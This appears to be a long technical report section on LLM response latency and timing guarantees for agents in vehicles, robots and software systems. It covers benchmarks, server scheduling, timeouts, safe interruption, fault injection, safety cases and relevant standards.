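Remote reasoning models are usually too slow for the vehicle in the worked example, which has 1.5 seconds at 10 m/s. *Latency-Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models for Natural-Language Robot Navigation* timed models on short robot commands. GPT-4o averaged 1.2 seconds (standard deviation 0.3), GPT-5 averaged 12.1 seconds (standard deviation 3.8), and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 9.6 seconds (standard deviation 9.1). DeepSeek-R1's large standard deviation suggests that some of its answers took far longer than average.

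The reasoning setting can affect response time as much as the choice of model. In one test in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), GPT-5's median time to the first token rose from 0.9 seconds at the lowest setting to 22.3 at the highest. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) reports average response times of 8.8 seconds for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 9.0 for GPT-5.2 and 18.2 for Gemini 3 Pro, but doesn't report how long the slowest answers took.

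*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) is one of the best records for models released in 2026. It covers about 4,300 sessions of everyday programming work by 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, most often with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Codex took an estimated 3.1 seconds to produce its first token, then typically wrote 61 tokens a second. At that rate, an answer of 214 tokens, the median length in the sessions, takes about 6.6 seconds, including the initial wait.

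The share of slow responses also depends on the provider. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared companies that host the same freely available models. Fewer than 0.3% of responses were slow at some companies, but almost 5% were at others. The researchers don't disclose what they counted as slow, and several of them work for a company that routes requests between such providers. Traffic peaked at 3 to 4 p.m. Beijing time and was lowest at 6 to 8 a.m., so a designer who tests only in the early morning will probably get overly optimistic results.

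### Ten calls in a row

An agent that uses tools usually calls its model several times for one task, and each call has to wait for the one before it. If each of ten calls is late 1% of the time and the calls are independent, the chance that at least one is late is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

To keep that chance down to 1%, each call could be late only 0.1% of the time.

Late calls often cluster in time, which changes how many tasks they affect. Suppose the service is slow for 1% of the day, and every call during that time is late. Then only about 1% of short tasks are affected, but all ten calls in each of those tasks are late. Duplicating calls to the same service would do little to help those tasks.

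Walia (2026), in *p50 vs p99 Latency*, measured real chains of ten calls, in which each answer became part of the next prompt. Walia works for DigitalOcean, the cloud company whose service the test used, and both models date from 2025:

| | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to first token | 1.2 s | 0.3 s |
| Median time for a whole answer | 1.9 s | 3.2 s |
| 99% of answers finished within | 2.9 s | 7.5 s |
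| Median time for ten calls | 20.9 s | 26.7 s |
| 95% of chains finished within | 28.8 s | 53.1 s |
| Slowest of 30 chains | 31.8 s | 20.4 minutes |

Maverick started its answers four times as fast but took longer to finish the task. In its slowest chain, one call produced its first token after 0.32 seconds, then stalled and took 19.8 minutes to finish. A time limit on the first token would not have caught the stall. The 99th-percentile figures are uncertain because they come from only 75 calls per model.

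The agent in the power-grid example had 40 seconds to decide. All 30 GPT-OSS chains would have met that deadline, but 30 chains are too few to show that later ones would. The slowest chain took longer than ten times the 2.9-second figure, so multiplying a percentile for one call by the number of calls doesn't give a bound. Walia notes that the prompts in a real chain keep growing and the load on the service changes.

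The number of calls is also uncertain. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, half of the developers' requests needed two tool calls or fewer, but one in 100 needed 113 or more. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Google's Gemma 4 model, with its reasoning switched off, took 786 rounds of model and tool calls on one data-analysis task. The model was stuck in a loop of failed file edits. Across the data-analysis tasks it ran without reasoning, 95% of its 2,757 attempts to edit a file failed, and it averaged 109 rounds per task, compared with 18 when reasoning was switched on.

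Tools can take longer than the model. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they accounted for 85% of the time spent on tools. The same tool can be fast or slow depending on the job: a command-line tool might list the files in a folder in milliseconds but take an hour to run a set of tests. The time limit should therefore depend on the operation, and the agent can start long jobs in the background and check on them later.

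A designer can bound the chain's total time by capping the number of calls and the time for each one. With at most ten model calls of up to 4 seconds each and ten tool calls of up to 6 seconds each, the agent stops within 100 seconds. Like a cap on tokens, these limits ensure that the agent stops but not that it has finished the task.

### What a shared server can promise

A company that runs its own server for a fleet of robots can control the order in which the server handles requests. Providers usually set two targets, which Bari, Hegde and de Veciana (2025), in *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference*, define as the time to first token and the time between tokens. The two conflict, because starting on new prompts sooner delays the answers already in progress. With D for the first target and S for the second, an answer of n tokens must finish within:

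D + (n − 1) × S

*VelServe* (2026) scores schedulers by this formula, with S set to 150 milliseconds. With one model and a mixed workload, its own scheduler handled at least 2 requests a second within the deadlines, compared with 1.06 for the best of five others and 0.10 for vLLM, a widely used serving program. These deadlines are far too loose for the vehicle, because at 150 milliseconds per token, a 70-token answer takes more than 10 seconds after the first token.

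*TimelyLLM* (Ling, Chen and Zhong, 2024) describes a server for robots with target response times of 1 second for ordinary tasks and 200 milliseconds for urgent ones. Once a robot has enough of a plan to start moving, the server pauses generating the rest and works on a more urgent request. This reduced the robots' total waiting time by up to 84%, but it doesn't guarantee that the server meets its targets. In the researchers' measurements, one model took 328 milliseconds to read a typical robot prompt and produce the first token, so it could meet the urgent target only if the server had already processed and stored most of the prompt.

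Waiting times rise steeply as a server gets busier. Ozbas and Bastopcu (2026), in *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers*, use a standard formula for a server that handles one request at a time. With λ for the number of requests per second and s for the time each one takes:

average wait = λ × average of s² / (2 × (1 − λ × average of s))

If every answer takes exactly one second, the average wait is 0.5 seconds at 0.5 requests a second, 2 seconds at 0.8 and 9.5 seconds at 0.95. The average wait is longer when answer times vary. If half the answers take 0.2 seconds and half take 1.8, the average answer time is still one second, but the average wait at 0.8 requests a second rises from 2 seconds to 3.3.

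Real servers handle many requests at once, and memory often limits how many. Each active request occupies memory for its prompt and for every token written so far. Dong and Cao (2026), in *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees*, add this up over all the steps of an answer. A request with a prompt of x tokens and an answer of y tokens needs at least:

xy + (y + y²)/2

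The queue grows without limit under any scheduler if the average of this figure, multiplied by the number of new requests per step, exceeds the number of tokens the memory can hold.

Suppose the memory holds 100,000 tokens and each step takes 20 milliseconds. With 1,000-token prompts and 200-token answers, the server can handle at most 22.7 requests a second. Doubling the answer length lowers the limit to 10.4. If 25 requests with 200-token answers arrive each second, about 1,400 will be waiting after ten minutes, and a new one will wait about a minute. The typical call in Zhu and colleagues' sessions carried about 119,000 tokens of earlier context, which is more than this server's memory can hold.

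Dong and Cao also prove that a server can keep its queue from growing forever by limiting how many requests it starts per step, provided there is enough spare memory. But the queue can still be long at times, so this doesn't guarantee that any given request will meet its deadline.

Other results show how hard such guarantees are. *LLM Query Scheduling with Prefix Reuse and Latency Constraints* proves that scheduling requests with shared prompt beginnings to meet first-token deadlines is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents* (2025) shows that a scheduler that never leaves the hardware idle while work is waiting can maximize throughput for single requests, but sometimes not for groups of cooperating agents.

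### Protecting urgent requests from a learned scheduler

Some servers use a learned program to decide which requests to accept. Tsai (2026), in *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners*, puts a simple guard around such a program, much as the Simplex design puts a monitor around an agent. The guard reserves places for up to B protected requests in each one-second window, and the server starts those before any others.

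If the server can handle C requests at once and each takes at most s seconds, a protected request first waits up to s for a place to become free. The server then works through the protected requests C at a time:

response time ≤ s × (1 + ⌈B/C⌉)

In Tsai's tests, s was 0.66 seconds for answers of about 16 tokens, and C was 4. With four reserved requests per second, the bound is 1.32 seconds. At 10 m/s, that would leave the vehicle 0.18 seconds for network delay.

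With the guard, none of the 2,880 protected requests was late, even when the learned program's predictions were badly wrong. Without it, 86% to 94% were late. The guard delayed other customers' requests, and about 98% of the unprotected requests in one run missed their deadline. When Tsai replayed a real pattern of bursts, the guard refused a third of the protected requests because they exceeded the reservation. For an agent with a fallback, an immediate refusal is better than a late answer because the fallback can start sooner.

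The bound fails if the server lacks the reserved capacity. When Tsai reserved more than the server could handle, 69% of protected requests were late. The 0.66-second figure is a measurement, not a proven worst-case execution time. Tsai estimates that longer answers, of 256 tokens, would need a deadline of about 8 seconds.

Tsai compares the guard with Chronos, a 2026 method by Marref, Tarmissi and Chaibi that proves worst-case bounds on the time to the first token and the time between tokens. Chronos accepts a request only if it can meet the request's deadlines. This test can be very conservative. When Tsai adapted it to a different server, under safe settings it accepted no requests with deadlines of 1.2 seconds or less.

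The methods make different assumptions:

| Method | Arrivals | Answer lengths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozbas and Bastopcu | Random and independent, at a steady average rate | A fixed number of reasoning tokens for each type of task | Average wait |
| Dong and Cao | Random, with a known average rate | Random, up to a fixed maximum | Whether the queue stays under control |
| Chronos | Only requests that pass its test | The longest possible answer | Bounds on token times |
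| Tsai | Any pattern, with a limit on protected requests per window | Capped, with a known longest service time | Bound for protected requests |

The assumption of independent arrivals is the least realistic for a fleet, as the San Francisco power cut showed.

### Timeouts, duplicates and a local model

A customer of someone else's service can't change its scheduler, but can limit the damage from a slow answer. The simplest way is to set a timeout after which the agent stops waiting. The designer should time the whole answer and check that it is usable. Li and colleagues found services that reported success but returned an empty answer or an error message.

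Retrying after a timeout can make an overload worse. If a server is 80% busy, 30% of its calls time out, and agents repeat those calls while the server still finishes the abandoned ones, its load rises to 104% and the queue keeps growing. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a similar failure in a test with 100 agents. After a brief fault at the provider, all the agents retried at the same fixed interval and exceeded the provider's rate limit each time. A quarter of the requests failed permanently. Random waiting times would have spread out the retries, but an agent with 1.5 seconds to respond has little time to wait.

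Sending the same request to two providers at once avoids that wait. If each is independently late 1% of the time, both are late only 0.01% of the time. But if half of the late answers are caused by the vehicle's own mobile connection, at least 0.5% of requests will still be answered late. Duplicates also double the cost. The agent can avoid most of the extra cost by sending the second request only when the first has taken longer than, say, 95% of calls do, which adds about 5% more requests. Two models may give different answers, so the software must act on only one of them.

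A small model on the vehicle's own computer keeps working when the connection fails, but it needs its own hardware and its answers will usually be worse. It must also start early enough to meet the deadline. If it needs up to 1.2 of the available 1.5 seconds, the vehicle can wait only 0.3 seconds for the remote model before starting the local one. It is simpler to start both at once and use the remote answer only if it arrives in time. Like any language model on the vehicle, the local one still needs a token cap and the verified fallback.

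### Stopping a software agent halfway

If a software agent runs out of time partway through a task, the fallback may have to deal with a state that nobody planned. For example, an agent changing a security setting on 40 servers might stop after 20, and the changed servers may no longer be able to communicate with the others.

A timeout also doesn't show whether an action happened. If an agent asks a bank to pay a €500 invoice and gets no reply, the request may have been lost, the bank may still be processing it, or the bank may have paid and the reply was lost. Sending the request again could pay the invoice twice, and giving up could leave it unpaid.

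Designers can make actions safe to interrupt in three ways:

- **Make them reversible.** The agent saves the old settings first, and a simple program that doesn't need the model can restore them within a known time. This doesn't undo what happened in the meantime, such as orders that customers couldn't place.
- **Make them harmless to repeat.** "Set the limit to 100" has the same result however often it runs, but "raise the limit by 10" doesn't. For a payment, the agent can attach a unique number so that the bank ignores any repeat with the same number.
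- **Prepare everything first, then commit in one short step.** The agent builds and checks the new settings beside the old ones, and a single switch puts them into use. If time runs out during preparation, the old settings are still in force.

With the last approach, only the switch needs a bounded running time. If the power-grid agent has 40 seconds and its switch takes at most 3, it must begin the switch by 37 seconds or abandon the plan. However long the model takes, the system won't be left half changed.

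A single database can usually commit all its changes together, but changes across two companies' systems are harder to coordinate. In the standard method, called two-phase commit, each system first guarantees that it can make the change, and a coordinator then signals them all to go ahead. If the coordinator fails after the first step, the systems stay consistent but may have to wait until it recovers, with no fixed limit on the wait.

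The record of completed actions should also be kept outside the model's conversation. Pandey and Singh found a fault in which two processes updated the same conversation at once and one erased the other's entry, yet every request reported success. If the missing entry recorded a payment, the model might order the payment again. An ordinary program that keeps its own list of payments can block the second payment.

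### Tasks with and without a safe state

How well these methods work depends on the task:

| Task | How to make it safe to interrupt | What to do when time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Editing software | Work on a separate copy | Discard the copy |
| Changing a server's settings | Save the old settings and switch in one step | Keep or restore the old settings |
| Paying an invoice | Give the payment a unique number | Ask the bank for its status before trying again |
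| Booking a flight and a hotel | Reserve both before paying for either | Let the reservations expire |
| Sending an email | Write a draft first | Leave it unsent |
| Permanently deleting data | Make and check a backup first | Stop, and restore from the backup |
| Managing shares in a falling market | Limit the amount at risk in advance | No option is free of risk |

Leaving an email unsent is safe only if nobody urgently needs it. If the email warns a hospital about a contaminated medicine, not sending it is dangerous, so the fallback should send a standard warning that people approved in advance.

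An agent trading shares has no safe state, because it can lose money by selling, holding or stopping. An agent that assigns ambulances has the same problem, since any delay can harm someone. It needs a simple rule that takes over at once, such as sending the nearest free ambulance, even though that choice will sometimes be worse than the agent's.

When no such rule is good enough, the designer's only option is to limit the possible harm before the agent starts. Suppose a trading firm can afford to lose €50,000 and assumes prices will fall by no more than 5% during a 20-minute stall like the one Walia measured. The agent may then hold at most €1 million in shares. If prices fall faster, the firm will lose more than it planned for, even if the agent recovers on time.

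## Testing the system and making the case that it is safe

A safety case uses the designer's calculations, proofs and measurements as evidence in a single argument that the system is safe for a stated use. All of this evidence depends on assumptions. An assessor, usually from outside the design team, then looks for places where the argument could fail.

### An order for the checks

Each check uses figures from the one before, so the assessor should work in this order:

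1. Recalculate the deadline from the hazard. The vehicle in the worked example has 1.5 seconds at 10 m/s only if it can see 30 metres ahead and brake at 5 m/s², so the assessor needs evidence for both, including on wet roads.
2. Label every time bound as proved, measured or estimated. "WCET: 4 ms" in a design document could be any of these.
3. Repeat the schedulability calculation with those bounds, including locks and work that can't be interrupted.
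4. Check the fallback's proof, then look for parts that the fallback shares with the agent.
5. Test the assembled system with the clock running, so that the world keeps moving while the model computes.

The third check can wrongly pass if the execution times it uses leave out delays caused by other cores. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* points out that programs on different cores slow one another down through shared hardware, which the scheduling rule doesn't control. The monitor, perception and local planner together needed 80% of their processor. If memory traffic from other cores makes all three run 30% longer, they need 104%, and no scheduling rule can make them fit. The assessor should ask what else was running when the engineers measured each execution time.

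### Injecting timing faults

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how the system responds. Suppose the vehicle's monitor checks every 0.05 seconds, switching to the fallback takes at most 0.1 seconds, and the monitor orders the switch when 0.15 seconds of safe time remain. The main tests are:

| Fault | How to cause it | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Late answer | Hold back the model's answer until after the fallback has taken over | The fallback starts braking in time, and the late plan has no effect |
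| Missing answer | Freeze the model's program but leave its connection open | The fallback starts braking in time |
| Answers out of order | Deliver plan 8 after plan 9 | The vehicle keeps following plan 9 |
| Prompt answer to an old observation | Give the model an image from two seconds ago | The software rejects the plan |
| Saturated processor | Fill the agent's cores and the shared memory with other work | The monitor and the fallback still meet their deadlines |
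| Stall during the switch | Freeze the monitor after it cancels the agent's plan but before the fallback takes control | The brakes engage anyway |

The third and fourth tests fail if the monitor checks only a plan's arrival time. In the pole-balancing system that Nesti and colleagues built, the channel from the neural network holds a single message, so each new command replaces the previous one. But the newest command can still come from an old observation. Each plan should therefore include the time of the observation it was based on, and the monitor should check that time.

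How long a fault goes unnoticed also depends on when it starts. The delay is longest for a fault that starts just after a check, and a few tests at random times may miss that case. If the system checks for faults every 50 milliseconds, a tester can repeat each fault at ten starting times, 5 milliseconds apart.

A stall during the switch is especially dangerous because neither controller is in charge. If the switch takes 0.3 seconds longer than allowed, a vehicle at 10 m/s can start braking 3 metres too late and hit the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s. One remedy is a hardware watchdog, a separate timer that applies the brakes unless the software keeps resetting it. The watchdog's waiting time then counts as one of the fixed delays.

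Testers should inject both constant and varying delays, because either kind can cause more failures than the other. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking*, trained a small neural network to drive on a simulated highway without delays, then delayed its actions while the traffic kept moving. With a constant delay of 0.1 seconds, the probability of a lane departure was 0.01%. With random delays that averaged 0.1 seconds, it was 0.63%, probably because some of those delays were much longer than the average. When the average was 0.2 seconds, the probability was 23% with a constant delay and 12% with random delays.

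### Log entries that give early warning

For every plan, the software should log when the sensor captured the observation, when the agent requested the plan, when the plan arrived, when it passed its checks and when it took effect. Engineers can then look for trouble before any deadline is missed:

| Log entry | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Action age | The oldest 1% of actions get older from month to month |
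| Safe time left when a new plan takes effect | The smallest values shrink |
| Fallback rate | The fallback takes over more often on the same routes |
| Late answers in a row | The longest run grows, even if the total stays the same |
| Tokens per answer | More answers reach the cap |
| The monitor's running time | The longest run approaches the assumed WCET |

Suppose the smallest amount of safe time left when a plan takes effect falls from 0.6 seconds to 0.4 and then to 0.2 over three months. No plan has been late, but another drop of that size would trigger the fallback. If the monitor runs longer than its assumed worst-case execution time (WCET), the schedulability calculation is no longer valid, even if nothing went wrong. A fallback rate that suddenly drops to zero also needs investigation, because the monitor may be broken and unable to call the fallback.

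Some evidence from ordinary driving suggests that such early signs can identify danger. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises work that the European Commission presented at a UN meeting in October 2026. The researchers used driving records that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measures separated crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time to collision scored 0.832. Nobody has yet published a similar test for action age or fallback rate, so designers have to choose those alarm levels from their own tests. Zheng and colleagues warn that thresholds set this way are operating evidence, not a formal guarantee.

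### What a test without misses can show

Suppose a system completes n independent runs without missing a deadline. If the true probability of a miss is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that still gives a 5% chance of a clean result is the 95% confidence limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 runs without a miss, the assessor can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At ten runs a second, or 36,000 an hour, this bound still allows nearly 11 misses an hour.

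Applied to the two systems that Nesti and colleagues built, the formula gives:

| System | Runs without a miss | Runs per hour | Misses per hour the test can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, round trip through the neural network | 10,000 | 900,000 | 270 |
| Rover, protected side | 3,000 | 36,000 | 36 |

The pole's figure is acceptable because a late command from the network only triggers the fallback. The rover's figure is much smaller but more concerning, because the protected side runs the fallback itself.

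Longer tests strengthen the evidence only slowly. To show that a system misses a deadline less than once in T hours, testers must run it for about 3T hours without a miss. A limit of one miss in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of testing, or four months. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion hours, would take more than 340,000 years on a single machine.

### Why real runs tell the assessor less

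The formula assumes that runs are independent, but an agent's runs rarely are. At ten runs a second, 10,000 runs take about 17 minutes, and the chip may stay cool, the road quiet and the network connection good the whole time. If the model becomes slow only on hot afternoons, 10,000 runs on one cool morning amount to a single observation, and they will miss the slowdown.

It is safer to count each drive as one trial and vary the weather, traffic and load between drives. Fifty such drives without a miss support the claim that fewer than about 6% of drives contain one. That bound sounds much weaker than 3 in 10,000, but it allows for misses that cluster within a drive.

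Zheng and colleagues recommend that testers looking for failures concentrate tests near the edge of the verified safe set, near the limits of each component's assumptions, and around the change from normal to degraded operation. These tests find more faults per hour than ordinary driving, but they aren't a representative sample, so the safety case also needs ordinary driving to estimate how often misses will happen on the road.

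### When an update voids the evidence

Timing evidence applies only to the configuration the engineers tested, including the model's parameters, the prompt, the GPU driver, the clock settings and every other program on the vehicle's computer. A new version of the model may write answers twice as long, and a new driver may distribute the same work differently across the GPU.

The architecture determines how much engineers must retest when they update the model. If the monitor and fallback have their own processor and sensors, a new model doesn't affect the safe set, the fallback's proof or the monitor's worst-case execution time. The engineers must still repeat the model's timing tests and the fault injection, mainly to find out how often the fallback will take over. If the model shares memory with the monitor, they must also measure the monitor's execution time again, because the new model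 may use the memory more heavily.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" in October 2026, under which authorities would regulate a manufacturer's processes for data, testing and change control instead of re-approving each model update. This would work for a fleet with frequent updates only if the change control includes new timing tests on the final hardware.

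### Choosing a fallback with model checking

Tests can compare only a few designs. Model checking instead calculates what can happen in a simplified mathematical model of the system, across every sequence of events the model allows. Su and colleagues used it to choose how their highway agent should hand over to a fallback when it was delayed. They worked in three steps:

1. They described the switch as a timed automaton, a diagram of states with clocks. A clock starts in each cycle. If the observation arrives before the clock reaches a threshold, the agent acts. Otherwise the fallback acts, and keeps control for a minimum number of cycles.
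2. They replaced each condition with a probability. For delays, they assumed a roughly exponential distribution with an average of 0.2 seconds, and they estimated the other probabilities from simulations. This produced a Markov decision process, a model that combines the designer's choices with chance events.
3. Their software, MOPMC, calculated which combinations of results any choice of switching rule could achieve.

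The designer could choose between two rule-based fallbacks and between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. The results were:

| Design | Less than 14.5 s from a collision | Less than 4 s behind the next car | Lane departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 10.0% | 50.0% | 11.5% |
| Fallback 1 after 0.1 s | 6.8% | 31.6% | 16.4% |
| Fallback 1 after 0.2 s | 6.6% | 31.3% | 16.4% |
| Fallback 2 after 0.1 s | 3.1% | 18.6% | 17.5% |
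| Fallback 2 after 0.2 s | 3.1% | 19.1% | 17.5% |

The choice of fallback made far more difference than the choice of threshold. Both fallbacks kept the car further from other traffic but made lane departures more common, because their rules considered only the distance and time to other cars. Neither would count as a verified fallback.

The software also identified targets that no combination of the four settings could meet, so a designer need not search for one. It then found the random mixture of settings that came closest to meeting them. In simulation, this mixture cut the first figure from 10% for the agent alone to about 4%, and the second from 50% to about 22%, but it raised lane departures from 11.5% to about 17%. These results closely matched the model's predictions, but many of the model's probabilities came from the same simulator.

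When the average delay was only 0.1 seconds, the same mixture made two of the three measures worse. Lane departures rose from 0.6% to 4.1%, and the share of time close to a collision rose slightly. Designers therefore can't assume that a switching rule chosen for one level of delay will suit a faster computer.

Su and colleagues call some of their limits "hard", but these limits apply to averages and probabilities. A vehicle can meet a limit of 17.4% on lane departures and still leave its lane regularly, so meeting such a limit doesn't guarantee that a system will meet a hard deadline. The model also assumes that the next event depends only on the current state, so it leaves out clusters of slow answers unless the designer adds states for a hot chip or a difficult junction. The typical results stayed stable when the researchers changed each probability by up to 15%, but this doesn't test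 for missing states.

### What the standards require

No single standard covers a replanning agent. An assessor in late 2026 has to combine several:

| Document | Status | Main relevance |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Timing and faults in road-vehicle electronics |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024 | Safety of AI components in road vehicles |
| AMC 20-193 | Issued in 2022, with a US counterpart from 2024 | Interference between processor cores in aircraft |
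| ASTM F3269 | 2021 edition | Monitors and fallbacks for complex aircraft functions |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approved in June 2026, not yet in force | Approval of automated driving systems |

ISO 26262, which defines the fault-tolerant time interval, requires an upper estimate of the software's execution time. It also requires engineers to show that less critical software can't block or delay critical software on the same computer, and it recommends fault injection among other test methods. These requirements suit the monitor and the fallback well.

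ISO/PAS 8800 extends this work to learned components. It sets out a process for deriving safety requirements, managing training data, building a safety argument and monitoring the component in use. It doesn't provide a way to calculate a WCET for a large model. ISO can issue a PAS, or "publicly available specification", before experts have agreed on a full standard, but must convert or withdraw it within six years.

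EASA, the European aviation regulator, warns in its guidance *AMC 20-193* (2022) that interference between processor cores could leave safety-critical software without "sufficient time to complete the execution". Applicants have to identify how programs can interfere with each other, limit the effects, and show that the software still finishes on time when the other programs are running. This is hard enough that Sharp, Standish and colleagues (2026) are working on a practical aid for people who apply the guidance, described in *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193*.

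The FAA's *AC 20-193* (2024), the US counterpart, exempts some cores that are linked only by conventional data connections, including those that act only as graphics processors under another core's control. The exemption doesn't amount to approval of a GPU's timing, and it doesn't cover cores linked by shared memory, as the CPU and GPU are on many small robot computers.

ASTM F3269 most closely matches the Simplex design because it applies the same arrangement of monitor and trusted fallback to aircraft. It is an industry practice, so an applicant still needs the aviation authority to accept it for the particular aircraft.

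### The new rules for automated driving

The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). There are two versions because countries belong to different treaties:

- Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.
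- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries that have joined a separate agreement, including the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, explains that each country then decides whether to adopt all or part of it.

Both rely heavily on the manufacturer's own argument. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the global version's main requirements as a safety management system; virtual, track and road tests; a full safety case; and monitoring and reporting after the vehicles enter service. A manufacturer therefore has to derive and defend its own deadlines, and the quality of the approval depends on how closely the authority checks them.

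Officials were already discussing gaps in October. One British paper identified requirements that have no matching assessment. Another suggested possible new requirements for what a car must do when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive, which was the problem in San Francisco.

China published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. A level 3 system relies on a human driver as its backup. If the driver fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the car may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach.

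### Where a large model has no accepted route

A large model can be part of an approved system if the safety case relies on the monitor and the fallback rather than on the model's answers.

There is no accepted way to show that a large model is safe when the model itself must meet a hard deadline. Engineers can't prove its WCET on a commercial GPU, and measurements give only the weak limits described above. Aviation software guidance also expects engineers to trace code back to written requirements, which nobody can do for billions of learned parameters. Zheng and colleagues list certification over a system's whole life as an open research problem.

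The position is less clear for road vehicles. Some manufacturers use end-to-end driving systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. The UN rules don't appear to exclude such a system, and an authority could approve it based on its safety case. But Japan told the October meeting that these models make it hard to understand decisions, reproduce behaviour and find the cause of an accident. It proposed that regulators identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. Until they do, each authority has to decide for itself what evidence is enough.

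A model that runs on another company's server is even harder to approve. The provider can change the model, the hardware or the number of customers sharing the server, and the manufacturer may not find out until answers start arriving late.
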